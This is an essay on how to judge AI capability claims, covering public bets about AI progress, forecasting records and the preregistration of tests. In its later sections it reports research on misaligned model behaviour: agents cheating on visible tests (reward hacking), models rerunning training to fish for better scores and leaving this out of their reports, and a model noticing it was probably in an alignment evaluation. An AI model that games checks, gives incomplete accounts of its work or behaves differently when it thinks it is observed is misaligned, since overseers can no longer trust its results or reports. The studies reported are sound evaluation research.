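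*Summits and Goalposts* quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner on why "AGI" has become a less useful term. Around 2006, it distinguished a hypothetical general system from existing programs, which did single jobs such as filtering spam. The term was vague, but every system at the time clearly fell short of it. Toner argues that today's best systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others', so it is no longer clear what the term refers to. People who disagree about AGI would do better to argue about a narrower claim, such as whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as the median player.

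### Four conditions for a justified change

A person who wants to change a criterion after seeing a result should be able to meet four conditions.

1. **Accept the old result.** Say what the system has shown under the old criterion, in words that a supporter of the system would accept.
2. **Give a reason that does not depend on who won.** Point to a fault in the test that would have been just as serious if the result had gone the other way, and preferably one that somebody had noticed earlier.
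3. **Risk something.** State the new criterion in full, including the harness, and name a result that would count against your own view and a date by which to look for it.
4. **Treat everyone alike.** Apply the new criterion to people and to rival systems, and report what it does to earlier scores.

Someone who meets only the first two conditions may well have found a real fault, but that fault does not yet support the opposite conclusion, just as a broken thermometer does not show that the patient is healthy. A critic who replaces each failed explanation with a wider one makes their position less probable.

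| Change | Accepted the old result? | Independent reason? | Risked something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyes's goggles test | Yes, she did not dispute the apes' choices | Yes, apes could have learned a rule during the trials | Yes, a pass would count against her |
| ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 | Mostly, o3 got credit for some fluid intelligence | Yes, the brute-force problem dated from 2020 | Partly, there was a target score but no statement of what passing would show |
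| ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 | Partly, the designers put an unknown share down to practice | Some, from the colour names | Yes, on efficiency, and they lost |
| Median human baseline | No model had passed or come close | Yes, luck affected the old baseline | The target stayed the same |
| Provider Adapter harness | Yes, ARC Prize reports both scores | Yes, the old software deleted reasoning | No, nobody has said which score decides |

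ARC Prize could use ARC-AGI-4 to fill the gaps in the last column. Before any model takes the test, it could announce that it will use the adapter score to judge whether a model matches people, and the standard score to judge which company's model is ahead. It could name the score at which it would conclude that models can produce new ideas of the kind tested. It could also predict how long models will take to reach that score, and say now what it will conclude if they reach it by the end of 2027.

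## What bets and written forecasts have shown

ARC Prize chooses the criteria for its own tests. In a bet, two people who disagree must agree on a criterion before either knows the result, and the loser pays. Several public bets about AI have now ended, and their records show how well such criteria work in practice.

### Five pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could paint a wide range of subjects, but it often confused who was wearing or holding what. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The missing skill is called compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a description specifies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected slightly better models to solve most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor thought the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard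 as building a full artificial intelligence, and the two bet $100 on who was right.

On June 1, 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give the best available model five prompts, such as one for a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, Gwern would decide.

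These terms were easier to meet than they sound. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten tries, and a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts.

Alexander declared victory after three months in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, which said Google's Imagen had satisfied the prompts about a cat, a llama and a basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots, and he counted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer. After many readers objected, Surge AI, which employs people to assess AI output, asked ten of its workers to judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, partly because the object near its tail might not have been a bell, and none thought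 any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that Imagen had satisfied one prompt out of five, and Alexander agreed to wait.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports how the bet ended. In January 2024 Surge AI gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, which angered prediction market users who had put a 62% chance on a win. By December 2024 Alexander thought a newer Imagen had scored three, but he could no longer reach Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, so he let the bet continue. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five scenes right at the first try. Gwern ruled in Alexander's favour after deciding that a yellowish ball was close enough to red. The result was far better than the terms required, since a model that got each scene right one time in ten would get all five right at the first try only about once in 100,000 attempts.

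In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, which Alexander had said the bet was about. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained models on them or on similar scenes. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row on a new prompt with five characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Alexander had also found a failure, on a long prompt about a fox, and compared it to a person's difficulty remembering many details after hearing them once.

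Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because Marcus also asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. The model could handle some new scenes but had trouble with more characters and unusual bodies. Alexander and Vitor could have tested how well it handled new scenes by agreeing on a rule for making prompts instead of on specific prompts. Four lists of 20 people, places, animals and objects give 160,000 possible scenes, and they could have waited until the last day to pick the test scenes. They could also have added details until the model failed, and asked human illustrators to draw the same scenes.

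### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a forum post claimed that the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years was above 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a given date.

Four of the seven milestones in the bet were test results: over 80% in every subject of MMLU, over 90% on the MATH set of mathematics problems, over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, a robot that could do the dishes reliably, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One person bet $500 at even odds with a deadline of January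 2026, and another staked $1,500 against $500 with a deadline of January 2030.

Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, when he thought he would almost certainly lose but had not lost yet. GPT-4, released that month, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects. Besiroglu conceded that December.

Scores on MATH had already jumped in 2022. One of the pair, apparently Barnett, then commented that they had about a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, and had only just downloaded it. Many of the problems needed only routine calculation, and the previous record of 6.9% belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. He concluded mainly that the dataset was easier than he had thought, and moved his AGI forecast forward by only a few years.

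Another user invited him to replace MATH with something closer to what he had thought MATH measured, and to bet again at the same odds. He declined because he knew of no better dataset and did not want to be careless again. He may well have been right about MATH, but without a new criterion nobody could check whether his more general view still held.

Barnett's later review found faults in most of the milestones. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. The computing power used in training had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years of that growth would easily have met the hardware condition. Most human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. Only the dishwashing robot still seemed a sound choice to him. He was shocked that he had not noticed these problems earlier, since much of the information was available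 when he wrote the terms.

The odds were also a problem, because someone who staked $1,500 to win $500 needed to be more than 75% sure of winning. A reader could therefore accept the forum post's 30% and still refuse the bet. Barnett, who needed only a 25% chance of winning, took the 2030 bet even though he expected to lose it. A person who expects a catastrophe also has little use for money afterwards. Commenters suggested that the sceptic should pay first and collect later if the world survives, as the economist Bryan Caplan did in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For these reasons, the small number of takers was weak evidence about what people believed.

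### An *Annals* paper by 2030

By March 2025, Besiroglu was betting on the other side. He and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet on whether AI could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the best mathematics journals. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance, spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper, and succeed by March 2030. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250 and would judge the outcome.

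This criterion is much closer to the original disagreement than a benchmark score is, but it relies on the honesty of a judge who stands to lose money. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying he expected to lose. He judged himself strictly, conceding in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results, although no AI paper had yet met the terms.

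In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt says he wrongly assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He thinks models do excellent work in a small part of mathematics and make up for missing human skills with superhuman abilities, such as their knowledge of the literature. So even a criterion taken from expert practice can mislead if it assumes that a model with some of an expert's skills has the rest.

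### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most ambitious of these bets is still open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The loser donates to a charity the winner chooses, giving $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus.

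At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning. He would have to give each task a roughly 90% chance of success, whether the outcomes are independent or the tasks all succeed or fail together. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity. The odds are therefore a looser guide to Brundage's beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet.

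Four of the tasks on the list are at the level of an ordinary adult, two at the level of an expert, and four at the level of the most gifted people. A system that did all six tasks in the first two groups would still need two of the last four to reach the required eight. Those four include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar.

A panel chosen by agreement will decide the bet. Its members may consult anyone, take months over a ruling and consider how general the successful systems are. They may also count a task that no system has attempted if they think a system could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". That is one party's opinion, and some of the strongest evidence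 came later.

**Learning almost any new video game within hours.** Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, reports that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June 2026 after about 50 hours of play. Pokémon is an old game with many published guides, so GPT-6 Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence. The panel would still have to decide whether those small games represent "almost any" game.

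**Reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.** Cotra's March 2026 post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, mentions agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly". Reliability is the main obstacle. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% chance of completing some easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years. At 90% reliability, the post predicts a limit closer to tasks that would take a person hours or days.

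**Making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement.** In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls this "truly, genuinely amazing" but points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. The calibre of the result is hard to dispute, but the amount of human involvement probably rules it out for this task. If the panel reads "scientific" narrowly, it would probably also rule the result out because it is a theorem.

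**Turning published proofs into a form that software can check** is the task closest to completion. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the new proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library have verified it. But the task is to convert other people's papers. Marcus and Brundage clarified that it requires success on all 20 of 20 papers, drawn from different areas and relying only on results already in the library or within easy reach of it. A panel could run that trial now.

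The other six tasks are following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing obituaries and legal briefs without inventing anything, and writing the prize-worthy books and screenplays. Marcus's opinion cannot replace testing them. For example, the panel could give a model films and novels on the day they are released and mix its answers with those of human viewers and readers.

These tasks could also test Marcus's explanation of the mathematical results. He says he predicted in 2024 that AI would advance further in mathematics, where software can check each step, than in fields without such checks. It would support him if models in 2027 can convert the 20 papers but still invent legal cases, and count against him if they can convert the papers and no longer invent cases. The bet as written records only the total, so the panel should publish its ruling on each task.

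### Ten forecasts for 2026

A forecaster can set thresholds without an opponent. In January 2026 Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August.

| Area | About 80% likely | State in August | About 20% likely | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
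| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | "Beaten in spirit" |

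The outcome of the last entry depends on a ruling about the word "write". AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs, and Cotra at first thought her forecast had clearly failed. Others then told her that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Her forecast did say "write", but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

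A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Cotra's 20% forecast gets a penalty of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the paper counts as done, but only 0.04 if it doesn't. She leaned towards the reading that made her forecast look worse, which makes her reading more believable, but two careful judges could still give scores that differ by a factor of 16.

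Cotra also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers on whether an AI had organized a birthday party. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened but gone undocumented, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened yet. Cotra agreed with Sol's answer but left the result unclear, because an agent might be able to organize a party if someone put enough effort into setting the agent up. A trial with a real party and a fixed budget would settle this better than a search for published examples.

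Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her table alone is weak evidence for that. If the paper counts, one of the five less likely tasks had happened by August, which is the number expected over the whole year at 20% each. Of the five more likely tasks, two had clearly happened and one probably had, with four months left. Ten forecasts are too few to tell whether hers were well judged or somewhat cautious.

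### Forecasts by groups

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected the same kind of forecasts from a larger group of 169 people, some experts and some "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
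|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors are not independent, because someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on every row. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

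A later group did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and much too low for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion, against an actual $30.4 billion).

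Forecasters predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual figure was 80.9%. Faults in the benchmark may partly explain the gap. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 items. If no honest solution could pass those items, the highest fair score was about 84%, which is below the forecast. Epoch AI doubted that faults explained the shortfall, because other analyses suggested an error rate of 5% to 10% and various models had together solved 87% of the items. However, models may have memorized some of those solutions.

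The survey also shows why accurate benchmark forecasts may do little to settle disagreements about AI's future. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that two people can predict the same scores and still disagree about how soon AI will transform the economy, because one of them thinks the scores mean less.

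### Clear criteria or faithful ones

Most of these bets gave up some ease of verification for more relevance to the underlying question, or the reverse. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to know whether dangerous AI was near, and a score above 90% on MATH is easy to verify but only indirect evidence of that. A Nobel-calibre discovery is much closer to what Marcus and Brundage disagree about, but they need a panel to recognize one.

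The choice of tasks can bias the result of a bet or forecast. Cotra notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Developers can train a model against any goal a computer can check, so clear milestones tend to be reached early. Someone who bets on slow progress and insists on clear terms has probably made the bet harder for themselves to win.

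Even experts with years to prepare can word a criterion in a way that doesn't fully capture its purpose. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof, which allows an outside force on the fluid, seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". The loophole doesn't make the proof less correct, but winning the prize would not show that the question mathematicians cared about most had been answered.

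One way to get both qualities is to write a clear rule for producing test cases and have judges rule on each answer. The rule stops anyone from choosing convenient examples afterwards, and the judges can tell whether an image shows a farmer. The terms should also say how many votes count as a pass, since Surge AI's workers split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail. The judges should not know whether a person or a model produced an answer, and the terms should provide for a replacement if a judge becomes unavailable, as Chen did.

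Broad discretion also creates a risk that the parties will argue about the panel instead of the criterion. They can reduce this risk by asking the judges to rule on borderline examples before the deadline. Marcus and Brundage have a good example in Alpöge's months of guidance. If the panel decided now whether that would count as "little or no human involvement", both men would know how it intends to read those words in other cases.

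### Whether anyone changed their mind

Some people changed their views. In the discussion under the 2022 offer, Barnett wrote that his median date for AI radically transforming human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Besiroglu went from betting against rapid progress to betting on it. Litt changed both his dates and his view of how models do mathematics. After reading Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, another writer withdrew a post that the two had criticized, although mainly because it was unconstructive.

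It is harder to show that the bets caused these changes, because everyone involved was also watching new models come out, and nobody compared them with similar people who had not bet. The 2022 offer did make its author read the MATH problems and look for weaknesses in his own milestones, which he might not have done otherwise. Dated forecasts can at least show which way people revised their views. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that three of the *AI 2027* scenario's authors pushed back their dates for superhuman coding during 2025, and that two of them brought theirs forward in early 2026. People responding to evidence would be expected to revise in both directions. Cotra's "again" is more worrying, since a forecaster who keeps having to revise in the same direction has probably been revising too little.

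Forecasters changed their dates more than their theories. Barnett said that his basic model of how AI would affect the world had not changed, because regulation, war and other delays could still keep impressive software from quickly transforming the economy. Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a brilliant result that led to little else. A month earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) had said that the company's latest results could be a step towards AGI or could have no generality at all, and that its report gave no failure rate or method that would help outsiders tell which. Alexander, who won the first bet, also kept his theory. He had always thought that real understanding is deep pattern-matching, and he took the five pictures as further support, although a critic who thinks the two are different could have predicted the same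 pictures.

Keeping a theory after losing a bet can be reasonable if the bet tested only a small part of it, but the loser should then be willing to name a better test. Marcus did this in 2025, when he predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered Alexander a new bet. "Easy to find" could mean finding six clear failures in under an hour, as Marcus had just done. Marcus also says he twice offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Because he and Marcus had not agreed on terms for a bet, Musk could make the second forecast without having to account for the first.

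Of the four bets, only the one between Marcus and Brundage came with an agreed statement of what a result would mean. Both men said that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they did not say what they would conclude from success on seven.

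## Can capability tests be preregistered?

Marcus and Brundage could have agreed in 2024 on what success at seven tasks would mean by adding one more sentence. Many researchers in medicine and psychology now routinely make such decisions by preregistering their studies, which means filing a dated, fixed record of the hypothesis, test, analysis and threshold before anyone knows the results.

### The record in medicine and psychology

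A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Researchers who choose their main outcome after the trial can report whichever one improved. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the main American registry opened, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two did. Registration may not be the whole reason, because ordinary care also improved, leaving new treatments less room to help.

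Registration also does little good if nobody compares the paper with the registry. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (*COMPare*, 2019) did so for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 58 of them, they found enough undeclared differences between the planned and reported outcomes to justify a letter to the journal.

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports. A journal's reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers collect any data, and the journal then promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

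A short calculation shows why 96% is hard to believe. If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and power is the chance that a study detects a true effect, then with the usual 5% rate of false alarms

> share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, the studies would need 96% power to produce their success rate, and psychology studies rarely come close to that. With 90% power, a 44% success rate would mean that a little under half of the hypotheses were true.

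The comparison does not show how much of the gap preregistration caused. Some ordinary studies with negative results probably never reached a journal, and some authors may have written their hypotheses after seeing the data. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 replicated earlier studies, which researchers often do when they doubt the original result. But only half of the other 30 supported their first hypothesis, so the replications explain little of the gap.

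### What a date cannot repair

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that psychology's main problem is weak theory, which preregistration does not fix. If a theory does not strictly imply a prediction, its supporters can dismiss a failed prediction, and a successful one gives the theory little support. If it does, anyone can check the reasoning, regardless of when the researcher wrote it down. An astrologer could preregister that people born in August are more likely to run companies, but if the prediction came true, having preregistered it would not make astrology a better explanation.

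Lakens (2019) proposes a more modest purpose for preregistration in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*: letting others judge how severely a study tested its prediction. Readers who can see the original plan know whether the researchers tried one analysis or twenty. Judging this does not require a strong theory. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can summarize patients' notes may have no theory of language models, but it still needs to know whether the vendor ran the test once or repeated it until the model did well.

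A clear, dated threshold can rest on a poor test, as critics rightly say and as Barnett found with most of his seven milestones. Registered reports partly remedy this, because reviewers can object to a weak test while there is still time to change it. For a capability claim, the most useful reviewer is probably someone who expects the result of a fair test to go against them.

### Preregistration in AI research

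Machine learning researchers have long guarded against wishful analysis by training a model on part of their data and testing it on the rest. But they can still choose among many measures, settings and comparison models after seeing the scores.

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, noted that NLP researchers rarely discussed preregistration. They drafted preregistration questions for different kinds of study and argued for registered reports. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed a short template for research that aims to predict outcomes. They worried about decisions that depend on the data and about researchers accidentally reusing test data.

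By 2026 some AI researchers were preregistering tests on a large scale. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which correct code always failed one visible test, because that test required a wrong answer. Agents were told not to use special tricks to pass the tests and to report if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer anyway.

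Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol with the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the analysis code and a range of predicted results for each hypothesis. Vaid could therefore use the results of one experiment to design the next, while still fixing the next one's analysis and predictions in advance. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. However, the team instructions contained an extra sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. A new experiment tested the effect of that sentence, and 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given it, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

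Vaid also separates what he planned from what he added. He dates any amendment and gives the reason, and he says that he planned the pooled analysis of all the experiments only after running them. But he will release the protocols only when a journal publishes the article, so readers cannot check the dates until then.

A preregistered threshold can also stop researchers from overstating their success. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested ways to filter what an AI assistant remembers about a user, so that it would not flatter the user or bring up irrelevant facts. They preregistered two criteria: an improvement of at least 10 percentage points, and no task losing more than 3 points of accuracy. Their filter cut failures by 8.8 points, and accuracy on personalized answers fell by 6.0 points. Although the improvement was statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹²)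 and many papers would have led with it, Liu and Ding say in their abstract that the filter missed both criteria.

Two good examples show that preregistration is practical, but not that it has changed AI research as a whole, since researchers who volunteer for it may be unusually careful anyway. Testing capability claims about commercial models raises further difficulties.

### Models that change during a study

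A plan for testing a model assumes that the model will stay the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies update and withdraw their models, sometimes without notice. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% on one test of whether numbers are prime. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

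The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in that example's test was prime, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had.

The best remedy is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. But many disputes concern commercial models that outsiders can reach only through the company's servers. For those, Michaelov and colleagues would like companies to offer fixed versions and keep old ones available for a reasonable period, with assurances that users can trust. They knew of no company that did all of this. Testers can at least name the version, run the whole test within a few days, and repeat some questions at the end to look for changes. However, a short test allows fewer questions, and nobody can check the verdict once the company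 withdraws the model.

### The harness and the search for better prompts

Outsiders who test a commercial product also test its hidden instructions, filters and tools. Michaelov and colleagues argue that these testers cannot tell how much of a score to credit to the language model itself. Small differences in setup can affect scores, as the extra sentence in the Vaid team's instructions shows. The choice of harness, the software that runs the model on a test, changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

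A preregistration can deal with this by making the claim about the complete product and naming the one harness whose results will decide the verdict. The model's advocates then get a fixed budget and a set of practice problems to search for good prompts, and they freeze their choice when time is up. The drawback is that a failure then counts only against what the model can do with that much prompting effort.

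This limit matters most when someone wants to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Declare and Justify* (Peter Barnett and Thiergart, 2024; not the Matthew Barnett who bet on the seven milestones) proposes requiring developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind such a claim. One assumption is that the testers drew out everything the model can do. Another is that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the test task. If a model could do the dangerous task some other way, failing the test would not show that it lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, especially for systems that might act on their own. They accept that their proposal could stop a great deal of development. A preregistration for an ordinary claim can use the same list of assumptions, stating which conclusion each one supports, without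 banning development when they can't be justified.

The plan should also include rules for scoring odd behaviour, such as cheating. METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier models, began to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It reports that the result depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat such behaviour. These choices can go wrong. About 22% of the submissions that Vaid's first automatic detector flagged were not cheating. Language models acting as blind readers checked every flagged submission, and he improved the detector for later experiments.

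METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Even a perfect plan would be of limited use if the developer could block an unwelcome result, so the developer also has to agree to publication before the test. If it refuses, outsiders will have to test the public version with less access.

### Tests that leak

Published questions can end up in training data, so Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that testers should assume a test has leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Most of the team worked for Kaggle, which runs AI competitions, so they had an interest in recommending competitions as the solution. But they also had more than a decade of experience with contestants who look for any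 advantage.

Some of the leaks they describe had nothing to do with publishing the questions. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organizers processed the files in order of their answers, so contestants could read the answers off the timestamps. In a contest about earthquakes, some teams found a research paper that described the test data.

A sealed test is one that a trusted third party keeps secret until the model takes it. Ideally, the model also runs on a computer that its developer cannot monitor, and the testers use each question only once. Sealing a test makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in it, which is a serious drawback given the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers from both sides should therefore inspect the questions in confidence, and the testers should publish them afterwards.

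Sculley and colleagues would accept less reproducibility in return for protection against leaks. They recommend keeping the procedure for making a test and replacing the questions each time. Later researchers can then repeat the procedure but not the exact test, so two scores may differ because one set of questions was harder. Testers can estimate the difference in difficulty by giving both sets to the same people.

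### An answer that newer models already knew

Epoch AI ran into this problem while testing whether models could do original research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one, then compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

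Neither model came close. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Its technique also slowed training. When the researchers compared results after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its report, and Sol did not mention them at all.

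Anyone setting a 25% threshold for this test would have needed to say which figure counted. They would also have needed to limit reruns, as they would for human researchers. The result is also hard to compare with human ability, because SDPO's inventors wrote a paper about an idea that worked, and most research ideas do not. A fairer baseline would be the results of several human teams with the same processor time and no knowledge of SDPO.

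Before Epoch AI finished writing up the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on part of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its report, but it had searched the starting code for that name while working. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization.

Astra's result is therefore poor evidence that it can invent techniques, but the newer models' failures are still informative. Neither Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 matched the original paper, even though both knew the answer. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate trial where it received the paper's text. Carrying out a known idea was evidently still difficult for these models. A preregistration could specify that if a model has access to the answer, its success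 will not count as invention, but its failure will still count against its ability to carry out the research.

Researchers can avoid the leak by using questions from unpublished papers. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls such tests shadow evaluations and describes plans to repeat them regularly. Each hidden answer is usable for only a few months, and finding one requires the cooperation of scientists with an unpublished result. Because every round uses a different problem, a higher score may mean only that the latest problem was easier. Using several problems per round would give a better estimate but require several times the resources.

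### Models that recognize a test

Models may behave better when they are being watched, as people often do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

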